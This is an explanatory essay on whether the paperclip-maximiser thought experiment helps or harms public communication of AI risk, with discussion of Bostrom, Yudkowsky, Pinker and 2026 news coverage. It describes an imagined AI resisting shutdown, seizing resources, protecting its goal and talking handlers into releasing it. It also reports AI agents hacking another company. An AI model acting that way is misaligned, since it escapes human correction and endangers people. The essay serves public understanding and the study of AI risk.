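# Does the paperclip example help or harm public communication of AI risk?

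## What is the paperclip example, and what would count as helping?

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined, very capable AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In the story, it wipes out humanity because people take up land, energy and metal that could go into paperclips, not because it bears them any ill will. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the story in 2003, and people who warn of existential risk from AI (a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's future) have told it ever since. They use it to explain misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it want.

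People who explain AI risk to the public disagree about whether to use the paperclip example. Some think such a trivial goal makes a serious warning sound ridiculous, while others think the argument depends on the goal being trivial. To judge between them, a reader needs to know the argument behind the story and what it would mean for an illustration to help.

### The story in Bostrom's paper

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), a six-page paper, mentions paperclips twice. Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and he warned readers against assuming that such a machine would have human motives. Its highest goal might be to serve humanity, with no wish to rebel, or it could have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist with all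 its might any attempt to change that goal. This passage describes no catastrophe and uses paperclips only as an example of a motive that no human has.

The disaster comes later, in a passage on the risks of development. Bostrom told the story in two sentences. A well-meaning team of programmers makes "a big mistake" in designing the machine's goal system. The resulting superintelligence has the top goal of manufacturing paperclips, and it turns first the whole earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom did not explain how the mistake came about, and nobody in his version asks the machine for paperclips. He then described a subtler case, which he called a false utopia, in which a superintelligence brings about a world that people today might find desirable but that has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing.

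Bostrom described his treatment as a "cartoonish sketch" of a few selected ideas. He also ended the paper by recommending that humanity develop superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could help us survive other dangers such as nanotechnology in warfare or terrorism. He was therefore not using the story to argue for halting AI, though campaigners may use it that way.

### The argument, step by step

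Bostrom did not number his steps in 2003, and he gave two of them their names only in 2012. In order, the argument runs:

1. Someone builds an AI that plans and acts better than humans do, well enough to get its way when people oppose it.
2. The AI has an arbitrary final goal (a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake), and greater intelligence does not correct that goal.
3. Certain intermediate steps serve the goal, as they would serve almost any other: gaining resources, avoiding shutdown, keeping the goal unchanged.
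4. Those steps conflict with human survival, because people depend on the same resources and might try to stop the machine.

Bostrom thought it plausible that the first superintelligence would have no rival. Even one that ran on an isolated computer and could communicate only by text might persuade its handlers to let it out.

The arbitrary goal rests on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) stated in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, a machine able to design new medicines might have the final goal of listing prime numbers, and its skill in chemistry would give it no reason to prefer curing people. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which are likely, so a critic can accept it and still doubt that any real developer would end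 up with a machine that has a paperclip goal.

Bostrom's second thesis is instrumental convergence. He argued that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these are useful to all of them. For example, a machine designed to make paperclips and a machine designed to prove a theorem would both benefit from more computing power, and neither could finish its task if someone turned it off.

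Bostrom had already worked out one part of this in 2003. Suppose an agent's top goal is X, and it considers rewriting itself to want Y instead. It judges that choice by its present goal, so it declines, because wanting Y would probably lead it to produce less X. Bostrom used this reasoning to reassure readers that a superintelligence which starts out friendly will not deliberately stop being friendly. The same reasoning implies that no one could persuade a paperclip maximiser to give up its goal. It holds only for an agent with a definite, clearly identified top goal, and Bostrom doubted that humans have one.

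The machine's goal conflicts with human survival because the machine ranks possible futures only by the number of paperclips in them. It would choose a future with no humans and *N* + 1 paperclips over one with humans and *N* paperclips, since human lives do not count in the ranking at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for more than two decades, argued that a paperclip maximiser does not hate you, but you are made of atoms that it can use. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) reproduced this argument in a list of Yudkowsky's claims in order to answer them.

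The argument depends on the word "maximise". A machine with the goal of making a single box of paperclips would have much less obvious use for the planet. The conclusion therefore needs a goal that more resources always serve better and a machine strong enough to take them, but it does not need malice. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this point about malice when he asked whether anyone would want to describe such a machine as a psychopath. The word implies a deviation from human norms, he wrote, and those norms never applied to a paperclip maximiser, any more than they apply to a nuclear weapon.

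None of this explains how an unwanted goal gets into a machine in the first place. Researchers distinguish two routes.

Outer misalignment happens when designers give a system the wrong goal or measure. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, gives an example. Designers who want happy people tell an AI to increase the number of smiles, and the AI rearranges human faces. Smiles are a proxy goal, a measurable target that stands in for what people want.

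Inner misalignment is a failure in which training produces a system with a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. Suppose they reward a robot for reaching a coin that is always at the right-hand end of the course during training. The robot may learn to run to the right instead of to the coin. This can happen even though the developers chose the right reward, and they won't see the difference in the robot's behavior until someone moves the coin.

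Bostrom describes programmers who make a big mistake in designing the goal system, which sounds most like outer misalignment. Yudkowsky has since said that he had inner misalignment in mind.

### Who thought of it first

Bostrom and Yudkowsky each have a claim to having invented the example. The earliest known public mention seems to be a message Yudkowsky sent in March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, a discussion group for futurists. He mentioned in passing an AI devoted to making endless paperclips, and didn't present the idea as new. Bostrom's paper came out later that year, but authors finish conference papers some time before they appear, so the dates don't show who had the idea first. The men knew each other's work. Bostrom's paper cited two of Yudkowsky's texts, one on whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement and one on friendly AI, but credited nobody for the paperclips.

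Later accounts differ on who came up with the example. According to its edit history, the wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, credited Bostrom, then conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky around 2003, and then Yudkowsky's mailing-list message. Yudkowsky has said that, as far as he knows, the idea was his. The question remains open, but answering it would not settle what the example is useful for. Communicators can use either man's version, as long as they know which one their audience is hearing.

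### Paperclips in the news of September 2026

In the second week of September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Newspapers then had to tell readers how that might happen, and two of the explainers that followed used the paperclip example, which is more than twenty years old.

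Sam Schechner of the Wall Street Journal wrote one of them in the week of the resignation, and the Hindustan Times ran it for Indian readers as *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*. Paper clips appear in the subheading and again in the body, after two more conventional scenarios, a secretly spread bioweapon and a trick that draws two nuclear powers into war. Barbara Ortutay and Kelvin Chan of the Associated Press wrote the other, which the Los Angeles Times ran on 23 September as *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). Its first sentence lists paper clip factories covering the earth alongside an unstoppable disease and a nuclear war. Claims Journal, a trade publication for insurance adjusters, ran the same article on 1 October as *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026).

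The example was already in use before the resignation. In May, TDWI (2026), a site for people who work with data, used the maximiser to teach instrumental convergence, the concept that in its view makes the story more than "an amusing hypothetical".

Journalists can also explain AI risk without the paperclip example. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), published on 11 September, answered the same question from readers without mentioning paperclips. Its example was a real event from that summer, when a swarm of 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. A handful of articles can show that writers still use the paperclip example and that some prefer a real incident, but not how readers responded to either. Coxon himself wrote that he needed to work on explaining how AI would end humanity, and that it is "very difficult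 to convey specific scenarios".

### Four ways to succeed

People can notice and remember an illustration, understand it as the speaker intended, believe the claim it illustrates, or act on that claim. They may do one of these without doing the next.

People who write about AI have kept using the paperclip maximiser since 2003, and it still appears in headlines, which counts in its favour on the first count. This doesn't show whether a newspaper reader can recall the story a week later, which only a test of readers could settle.

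The Associated Press article shows how writers remember the story but alter it. Ortutay and Chan retold the outline faithfully, with the earth and then parts of space turning into factories, but they explained its point with Bostrom's words about a false utopia, which he had written about his other, subtler case. Hardly anyone would mistake a planet of paperclip factories for a utopia, so readers will struggle to connect the explanation to the example. In both news versions, someone has also told the machine to make paperclips, whereas Bostrom described only a mistake in the design. This changes the story from one about a goal that nobody chose to one about a careless order.

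Belief is harder to define, because people can believe that a very capable system with the wrong goal could destroy humanity, whatever the goal is, without believing the paperclip story. A person may understand every step of the argument for that claim and still reject one, or may not understand it well enough to reject anything. When Yudkowsky asked Caplan which parts of the argument he denied, the first item on the list was the orthogonality thesis in its technical wording. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but said the rest of the item was so full of jargon that he did not know whether he agreed. He is an economist who is used to abstract argument, so his difficulty suggests why people who explain AI risk want a story to tell.

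Judging the paperclip example by whether it leads people to act is also difficult, because the same worry can lead them in opposite directions. Bostrom took the danger seriously and recommended building superintelligence soon and carefully. David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a nonprofit working on large-scale risks from AI, told the Los Angeles Times, "We need to stop AI now." Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%, and he leads research at Anthropic on steering and controlling future systems. Even if the example had persuaded all three equally, they would not have done the same thing, so anyone who claims that it encourages or discourages action needs to say which action they mean.

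Two conditions apply to all four kinds of success. First, the result must not depend on a misunderstanding. If a listener backs a new law because she now expects robots to hate humanity, she may withdraw her support when someone corrects her. Second, the example must work better than what the speaker would otherwise have said. A speaker with two minutes on the radio can tell the paperclip story, tell a different one, or state the claim in plain words. The paperclip story helps only if it leaves the audience better informed or more ready to take the risk seriously than the alternative would have. No known experiment has compared it directly with another illustration, so much of what people assert about it is opinion, and some is inference from studies of other messages. Neither should be given as much weight as a measured effect.

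The audience matters as much as the measure. A member of the general public usually meets the story in a paragraph or two, among other alarming scenarios, and has nobody to ask about it. A machine-learning researcher knows how developers train these systems and will want to know when in training such a goal would appear. A vivid story will not make up for a speaker's failure to answer. Policymakers have to decide what a law should require. The Hindustan Times article mentions a bill from two members of the US Congress, Nathaniel Moran and Ted Lieu, that would oblige developers of powerful models to have "kill switches". Remembering only the mountain of paperclips would not help a legislator judge that bill, but a legislator who understood why a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown would ask whether the switch would still work when needed.

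## Why choose a goal that nobody cares about?

Bostrom could have given his imagined machine almost any goal. *The Superintelligent Will* lists making paperclips alongside counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay and calculating the decimal places of pi for ever. Hardly anyone cares whether a machine succeeds at any of these. People who defend the paperclip example think it works for that reason, and they give several arguments, some much better than others.

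### A danger without a villain

Most stories about dangerous machines supply a motive that people recognise, such as revenge, pride or a wish to be free. A trivial goal removes that motive. Nobody supposes that a paperclip maximiser has a grudge, so if it is dangerous, the danger must come from what it can do and from its indifference to people. In a 2014 interview quoted by IFLScience, a popular science site, Bostrom said that "its actions would pay no heed to human welfare". In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, which first ran in The Dispatch, the journalist Jesse Singal reported this autumn that people who expect a catastrophe still often cite the example to show that malice is not necessary.

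An objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker shows why defenders of the example want a machine without a humanlike motive. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post on a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes Pinker's complaint that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He asked why clever robots would want to depose their masters, and wrote that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Bostrom could agree with that last point, since it is close to the orthogonality thesis. But the paperclip maximiser has no urge to dominate anyone. It takes over because it needs metal and energy, and because people might turn it off. Pinker can still reject the story, perhaps by denying that anyone would build such a machine, but his complaint about alpha-male psychology doesn't apply to it.

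An AI that is indifferent to people can still have a reason to get rid of them. In the same interview, Bostrom said the AI would quickly realise that it would be better off with no humans, because humans might decide to switch it off. A speaker who describes human extinction purely as a side effect leaves out this reason.

### Nothing to cheer for

The LessWrong wiki gives a different reason for the choice, which is that paperclips have "little apparent danger or emotional load", unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

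A goal that people care about would distract the audience. If a machine built to win wars kills everyone, listeners will blame the goal and conclude that nobody should give weapons to an AI. If a machine built to cure cancer kills everyone, some listeners will start to weigh the cure against the risk, and one who has lost a parent to cancer may be thinking about that parent instead. Paperclips prompt none of these reactions, so listeners can focus on how the machine behaves.

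A goal that nobody cares about also gives the audience no stake in the outcome, and it can make the whole warning sound silly. A communicator may decide to use a goal people care about despite the distraction.

### Cleverness and good taste

Making as many paperclips as possible would be stupid for a human, who also wants love, variety and a long life, but it is a success for a machine with no other goal. Many people still expect that a machine clever enough to conquer the world would also see that paperclips are pointless. The LessWrong wiki concedes that the machine's behavior may look more like "super-stupidity" than superintelligence.

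Optimists expect a superintelligence to have good goals. If the example were about a superintelligence that wanted to cure cancer, they could listen to the whole story without noticing that assumption. A goal that no sensible person would choose makes listeners ask where a machine's goals come from.

Bostrom traced the mistake to the habit of treating other minds as versions of our own. He wrote that the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to us about as different as two people can be, but that their minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. He also cited Yudkowsky's observation that old science fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and apparently never considered whether an insect would. Someone who assumes that a superintelligence must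 outgrow paperclips makes a similar mistake by expecting it to share human ideas of what is worth wanting.

Some philosophers think that certain desires are irrational in themselves, which might seem to support the optimist. Derek Parfit imagined a man who never cares about pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday, and so would accept agony on a Tuesday to avoid the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit called this preference irrational. Bostrom did not dispute that, but replied that the man could still be an excellent planner. By "intelligence", Bostrom meant only skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. This answers the philosophical objection, but it relies on a narrower sense of the word than most audiences use, since to many people "intelligent" includes some wisdom about what matters. A speaker could avoid this confusion by describing the machine as extremely good at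 getting what it wants.

A trivial goal may not be a simple one. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a goal like paperclips than one with human values, but the philosopher Petsas pointed out that even "paperclip" is an abstract idea that somebody has to interpret. If an object must have some chance of being useful to count as a paperclip, the maximiser becomes considerably less threatening, presumably because paperclips are useful only if there are people to use them. Programmers could settle some questions of interpretation in advance, but not all of them. A defender of the example can answer that the machine need not share our idea of a paperclip, and might fill space with tiny shapes that people couldn't use as paperclips. That would still be a catastrophe, but the example would no longer describe a machine that does exactly what someone wrote down.

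### Any goal, or any unlimited goal?

The most ambitious argument for the paperclip example is that it shows the danger does not depend on the goal, because if even making paperclips leads to ruin, so would pursuing anything else. But the story combines two features, a trivial goal and a machine that maximizes it. One could find out which feature causes the harm by changing one at a time while keeping the machine equally capable.

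| | Limited goal | Unlimited goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Trivial** | Make one box of paperclips by five o'clock | Make as many paperclips as possible |
| **Valuable** | Diagnose one patient by five o'clock | Learn as much as possible about curing disease |

An unlimited goal leads to catastrophe whether it is trivial, as in Bostrom's paperclip example, or valuable. A machine built to cure disease could always learn more with more laboratories and computers, so it would have the same reason as the paperclip maker to take the land and the power supply, and it would keep looking for cures even after every patient had died. The LessWrong wiki describes a similar case, in which an AI with the goal of solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, turns all available matter into processors.

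The limited goals mostly remove the pressure, because controlling a planet after five o'clock would not improve the machine's score in either task.

So both disasters come from the lack of a limit. The triviality of the goal changes what the audience notices, but not what the machine does. But paperclips are such an odd goal that they can distract the audience from "as many as possible", the phrase the outcome depends on.

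Limiting a goal is harder than it looks, though. *Superintelligence 12* describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can always become slightly more certain that there are ten. If it is 99.99 percent sure, another camera and another recount would raise that figure a little. Since the agent cares about nothing else, it has no better use for the world's resources, so capping the number of paperclips doesn't limit the resources it would use. A five o'clock deadline helps more, because nothing the agent does afterwards can change how many paperclips existed at five. The post also lists short time horizons, goals that take few resources to fulfil and an aversion to risk as features that make grabbing resources less attractive. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation starts from an agent whose goal "extends some way into the future".

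A limited goal can also lead a machine to kill people for reasons unrelated to resources. In the LessWrong wiki's example, a machine with the goal of eliminating cancer could succeed at once by vaporising all humans, since the goal doesn't include keeping patients alive. The paperclip story cannot illustrate this kind of failure well, because its goal was never about people.

Real agents usually want more than one thing, and whether a second goal helps depends on how the machine combines them. Suppose it ranks outcomes by the score

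*P* + *wH*

where *P* is the number of paperclips, *H* is 1 if humanity survives and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the number of paperclips that humanity's survival is worth to the machine. It will spare us only if *w* is larger than the number of extra paperclips it could make by getting rid of us. With a planet's worth of metal at stake, a small *w* is no protection. It would be safer if human survival came first and paperclips only broke ties, or if the machine gained nothing from paperclips beyond the first thousand and had no reason to keep recounting them.

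Readers of *Superintelligence 12* argued about this in the comments. One cited the economist Herbert Simon's observation that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. The commenter wanted everyone to drop paperclip maximisers, since they "have little to do with how minds will eventually be designed". Another replied that human minds are messy products of evolution, and that someone who wrote a mind from scratch could give it a single goal. Neither offered evidence about what developers would build, and the paperclip story isn't evidence of that either. The story supports a narrower claim than its defenders sometimes make: a very capable machine is dangerous if more resources always serve its goal and people's survival counts for little or nothing in it.

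### What an unrealistic case can establish

Philosophers often use cases that nobody expects to meet. In the trolley problem, which began with a 1967 paper by Philippa Foot, a runaway tram is heading for five people, and the driver can steer it onto a track where it will kill one. In a later version by Judith Jarvis Thomson, a bystander can save the five only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into the tram's path. In both cases one person would die to save five, yet many people would steer but not push, so something besides the numbers must matter to them. The uncertain speeds and injuries of a realistic accident would hide this.

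The paperclip story also removes distractions, and it works best against a universal claim. If someone says that every sufficiently intelligent machine would want worthwhile things, one coherent counterexample is enough to refute them. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defended the counterexample by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe, both as theoretical agents too impractical to build and as physically possible ones. Like the orthogonality thesis itself, this is a claim about what can exist, and no argument of this type yields a probability.

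Philosophers use the trolley problem to study people's judgments about what the driver should do. The paperclip story instead requires people to predict what a machine would do, and an audience's feeling that the story is plausible or ridiculous is not evidence of what the machine would do.

Erik Larson raises a broader form of this doubt in *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 7 October 2026), arguing that we learn less about artificial intelligence from thought experiments such as the paperclip maximiser than about our own intuitions and fears. *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, April 2026) had made a similar point, that tales of AI that develops a will to survive and commandeers resources "say more about us than they do about language models".

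Larson is right about the limits of the evidence. The idea that one fixed goal could govern an entire mind is an intuition, and retelling the story does not test it. His point about fears fits paperclips less well. The author's preoccupations dominate the story of the giant insect on the magazine cover, whereas Bostrom's choice of goal keeps most of ours out. An intuition may also turn out to be correct. Larson recalls that Einstein, at sixteen, wondered what the world would look like if he could run alongside a beam of light, and that this gradually led him to special relativity. Physicists accept the theory because of measurements, not the daydream. Similarly, the paperclip story can suggest a question, such as whether capable systems with ordinary goals resist shutdown, but only tests on real systems can answer it.

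### Do people remember it because it is strange?

Defenders also say that an odd example is easier to remember. Psychologists have studied a similar effect, called the bizarreness effect, by showing people ordinary and bizarre items (such as a dog chasing a bicycle and a dog riding one) and then testing their memory. People tend to remember the bizarre items better when the list mixes the two kinds, but this advantage is much less reliable when every item is bizarre. *The item/order account of word frequency effects* describes an explanation by the psychologists DeLosh and McDaniel, in which people have to work harder to process an unusual item, so they learn more about the item itself and less about the order of the items.

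Other experiments also suggest that an item has to stand out from its surroundings. *The role of the frontal cortex in memory* tested recall of one odd word in a list of words that otherwise belonged together. When the odd word came fifth or later, people recalled it better than a word in a list of unrelated words. When it came first, they did no better, presumably because they had not yet seen a pattern for it to break. In a small experiment with pictures, *Local context influences memory for emotional stimuli* found that people recalled negative pictures much better than neutral ones when they saw both in one list (an effect size of 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1). When each list held only one type of picture, the effect size was 0.03, too small to distinguish from chance.

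None of these experimenters tested stories about AI, but their results suggest that the paperclips should be more memorable when the examples around them are less strange. They should therefore be easier to remember in The Wall Street Journal's September explainer, which put them after a bioweapon and a nuclear war, than in a talk that consists entirely of strange thought experiments.

A striking example may also make the text around it harder to remember. In the picture experiment, people recalled fewer neutral pictures when the list also included negative ones. *Emotional salience modulates the forward-flow of memory* notes that an emotional item can weaken memory for its neighbors, although the findings are mixed. If strange items have a similar effect, a reader might remember the paperclips but forget the adjacent sentence explaining why the machine was trying to make so many. This is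 a guess, because the experiment tested memory for lists of pictures, not arguments.

### Two million paperclip makers

The example has also reached people as a game, *Universal Paperclips*, which the game designer and professor Frank Lantz released in October 2017. Two million people had played it by the time of an interview quoted in *2017*, the game's entry in the series 50 Years of Text Games. The player is the AI and starts with only a button that makes one paperclip at a time. The player sells the clips, buys wire and machines, and must win human trust to get more computing power. Curing male baldness earns twenty points of trust and world peace earns twelve. Both are valuable, but the player pursues them only to make more paperclips. Later the player uses up the Earth and then the rest of the universe, which holds enough matter for about 3 × 10<sup>55</sup> paperclips.

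Lantz thought the game let people feel what the orthogonality thesis describes. He said the player is intelligent and yet "completely and utterly entranced by this arbitrary goal to make paperclips". Schmalzer, in *The Ontology of Incremental Games*, likewise argued that players learn to think like the machine. This may be the best use anyone has made of the trivial goal, because the idea that a clever agent could devote itself to paperclips is harder to dismiss after an evening spent playing the game than after reading about it.

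Still, we can't tell from the number of players what they concluded from the game. One reviewer saw a parallel with capitalism, which he described as a distributed intelligence that is subsuming the planet under the logic of profit. Others wrote mainly about how hard it was to stop clicking. A fun game can also be popular with people who think its premise is nonsense.

### Remembering without believing

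People can remember a claim well and still think it false. An experiment on advertising suggests that seeing an implausible claim a second time does little to make it believable. Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2020), in *Source memory for advertisements*, showed 122 students 80 statements about invented products. Half were plausible, such as a claim that some glucose tablets had done well in a standardised test, and half were implausible, such as a claim that only one brand of cornflakes makes breakfast irresistible. A label attributed each statement to an advertisement or an independent testing institute. After about ten minutes of memorising digits, the students took a surprise test that mixed the old statements with 80 new ones. They rated how credible each statement was, then said whether they had seen it before and where it came from.

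The students did not come to believe the implausible statements. On a scale from −3 to +3, the ones they had already read averaged about −1.6 at the test, slightly lower than at first reading, while the plausible ones averaged about +0.8.

Exaggerated claims about cornflakes are very different from a story about the end of the world. But the students had also largely forgotten which label went with which statement, and when they had to guess, they tended to attribute the implausible ones to advertising. Someone who hears the paperclip story on the radio might likewise remember it for years, forget that a philosopher told it to make a point about goals, and attribute it to hype.

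## Does the example make the warning sound absurd?

People who call the paperclip example absurd may mean that it sounds silly, so audiences stop listening before they reach the argument. Or they may mean that it assumes something false about machines or the people who build them. Critics often conflate these complaints. Changing the example while keeping the argument could address the first but not the second, because a more sober example would rely on the same assumption.

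### Listeners who gave up

Jeff Kaufman, a blogger interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), kept meeting people who doubted that superintelligence deserved priority and wanted an example of what could go wrong. In *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* (2017), he wrote that all the examples he had seen seemed "kind of silly" and that none had made him think "yes, I see how that could happen".

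Kaufman's list of examples began with Bostrom's paperclips, though he was fairly sure that Bostrom had not meant them to be realistic. It also included a machine that calculates pi, two medical projects and a robot that practises handwriting. His complaint was therefore about examples of this kind in general, including those with a more worthwhile goal.

Kaufman worried that the examples invite an obvious reply beginning "but why wouldn't you just ...". A listener might ask why the programmers wouldn't just tell the machine to stop at a million paperclips, or turn it off. A speaker can answer both questions, but each answer takes longer than the story, and Kaufman found that critics are much less willing to engage with examples that invite this reply. He thought other existential risks were easier to illustrate; someone warning about nuclear war, for example, can simply describe one.

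A newcomer to effective altruism gave a harsher account on the movement's online forum in 2022. The first things this person read about AI risk were the paperclip maximiser and "foom", the idea that an AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtakes humanity almost at once. The newcomer dismissed the case as too stupid to think about, but reconsidered after reading another writer's essay. The essay left out self-replicating nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement and superhuman persuasion, and started from things most people already accept, such as that computers are fast, store a great deal and can out-plan the best chess players. The newcomer concluded that talk of paperclips and sudden takeoff probably does more harm than good.

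This is the clearest description of a listener losing interest, but it doesn't show that paperclips were the cause. The newcomer met them together with foom, and everything the more persuasive essay left out concerns how an AI would gain power, not its goals. The newcomer might have accepted a paperclip story with a slower takeoff.

About a decade ago, Mark O'Connell spent months listening to Bostrom and others who feared AI, and wrote a book about them, *To Be a Machine* (2017). In The Irish Times of 19 September 2026, he called the paperclip maximiser "a deliberately absurd thought experiment" and said that he didn't believe the warning then and doesn't now. But the idea fascinated him, and he still remembers it well enough to joke about it. Anthropic owes him several thousand dollars from a copyright settlement, and he jokes that an AI that wiped out all life to avoid paying would be a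 classic case.

O'Connell's stated reasons for disbelief also have little to do with paperclips. He thinks apocalyptic talk feeds hype and attracts investment, since a product powerful enough to end the world must also be powerful enough to make its owners rich. A more realistic example would not remove that suspicion, and might strengthen it by making the product sound more impressive.

### The absurdity heuristic

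Yudkowsky, who may have invented the paperclip maximiser, also wrote an early account of why people might dismiss it. *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007) describes the habit of judging a claim false because it sounds ridiculous. The less an event resembles what we normally see, the less likely we think it is. His examples were an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward, dead people coming back to life and machines thinking.

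Dismissing claims that sound absurd usually serves people well, because most such claims are false and nobody has time to investigate them all. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Absurdity heuristic* recommends the habit as a way to detect nonsense but warns that it can fail.

Yudkowsky described three situations in which an idea's apparent absurdity misleads us. Sometimes we know a law that should override appearances, as when someone calculates that a helium balloon will rise. Sometimes we have more abstract evidence, such as study results, and ignore it because the conclusion sounds wrong. And sometimes we are looking so far ahead that the present is a poor guide. In 1913, the radio pioneer Lee de Forest was accused of fraud for selling shares in a company on the promise that the human voice could soon be transmitted across the Atlantic. His accusers called such statements "absurd and deliberately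 misleading".

Yudkowsky went further and claimed that, over the last few centuries, people who ruled out absurd-sounding futures did worse than if they had said "I don't know". A commenter objected that he was looking only at the absurd things that had come true. Most absurd predictions people made in 1900 presumably failed, and nobody remembers them.

Numbers that another commenter suggested help to settle this. Suppose that ten predictions sound absurd and one of them comes true. We can score forecasters by the probability they gave to what actually happened:

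| Chance given to each prediction | Probability given to the actual outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 percent ("absurd") | 0.99<sup>9</sup> × 0.01 ≈ 0.009 |
| 10 percent ("unlikely") | 0.90<sup>9</sup> × 0.10 ≈ 0.039 |
| 50 percent ("I don't know") | 0.50<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.001 |

The forecaster who called predictions absurd did about four times worse than the one who called them unlikely, but about nine times better than the one who claimed to know nothing. Neither Yudkowsky nor his commenters had a count of how often absurd-sounding predictions come true. If one in ten does, sounding absurd is a reason to doubt a claim but not to dismiss it, whereas dismissal looks much more sensible if only one in a thousand does.

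A listener can also apply the heuristic to the wrong claim. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines someone who hears about evolution, knows that monkeys can't turn into humans, and refuses to think about it any further. That person is rejecting a crude picture of the theory, and someone who laughs at a planet of paperclip factories may be doing the same. A listener can reasonably think that this particular disaster will almost certainly never happen, but the general claim is bound to be more probable because it covers every unlimited goal a machine might have. However, biologists can also show a doubter fossils, and the paperclip story comes with no similar evidence.

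Yudkowsky also suspected that people are especially sensitive to absurdity when it might be a sign of cheating. We may shrug at a man who says he saw a little blue man, but we react more strongly if he says the little man will bring us a pot of gold in return for our wallet. This was only a guess, but it fits O'Connell's column, in which he treats an unlikely story from people seeking investment as part of a sales pitch. If the guess is right, the paperclip example will sound more absurd from a company raising money or a campaigner asking for a donation than from a philosophy lecturer who wants nothing from the audience.

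### Too clever to misunderstand

In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Steven Pinker ridicules several disasters that people use to illustrate AI risk. A machine told to control the water behind a dam floods a town. Another turns everything within reach into paperclips, including our bodies. A third, told to make people happy, tiles the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. "I am not making these up", he assures the reader. He then argues that the scenarios refute themselves.

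Steven Pinker says scenarios like the paperclip example depend on two premises. The first is that humans are gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The second is that the AI is brilliant enough to transmute elements, yet so stupid that it causes havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding".

His case against the stupid genius, set out in steps, is this:

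1. A machine that could turn the planet into paperclips would have to be extraordinarily intelligent.
2. Intelligence includes working out what a speaker means, and choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals.
3. The machine would therefore know that whoever asked for paperclips did not want to die for them.
4. A machine that knew this would not kill people to make paperclips.

Pinker's argument needs the fourth step, which he does not state separately and which does not follow from the third. Understanding what people want is different from wanting it. A con artist understands that his victim wants to keep her savings, and he uses that understanding to take them. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser could explain very well why its makers would be horrified and still keep making paperclips.

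This reply relies on a principle that Pinker himself accepts. When he argues that clever robots would not want to enslave us, he writes that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence". If so, the goal of doing what people intend is extraneous too, and somebody has to give it to the machine. He can't use the separation of intelligence from goals to rule out a machine that wants power, then ignore it when he rules out a machine that doesn't care what we meant.

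He might answer that his second step covers this, because balancing conflicting goals is intelligence. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes him as saying that a system pursuing paperclips and oblivious to everything else would be "artificially stupid". But skill at balancing goals does not determine which goals a machine has, and a machine with only one goal has nothing to balance. Calling that machine stupid does not make it any less able to acquire metal.

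Some people suggest that if the machine will understand what we mean, we could simply instruct it to do what we mean. The usual reply is that its builders have to give it goals early on, when it may still be too limited to understand that instruction. By the time it understands what they meant, it is already pursuing the goals they actually gave it and has no reason to correct the mistake.

This reply was more convincing when people imagined programmers writing a goal by hand. Large language models learn a great deal about what people mean during training, and they mostly do what their users intend. Some critics think this should have reassured those who gave the warning. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, is not reassured. When the host of the *Clearer Thinking* podcast asked him why helpful chatbots should not give us hope, he compared AI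 training to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving children, and we understand this, but many of us use contraception. The analogy shows that a process can produce a mind that understands what the process favoured but wants something else, though not how often AI training will do so.

Pinker's objection also works much better against versions of the story in which someone orders the paperclips, as in O'Connell's column and September's news explainers, because listeners ask why such a clever machine would take the order so literally. Bostrom's original contains no order to misunderstand. A speaker who tells it that way avoids this objection, though a listener may then ask how the machine got the wrong goal.

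### Would anyone build it without testing it?

The reply about understanding and wanting doesn't address Pinker's other premise. Even if a machine could understand us and not care, he doubts that competent engineers would build one and give it control of the world. He says that technology develops in small steps and that people test it before they use it.

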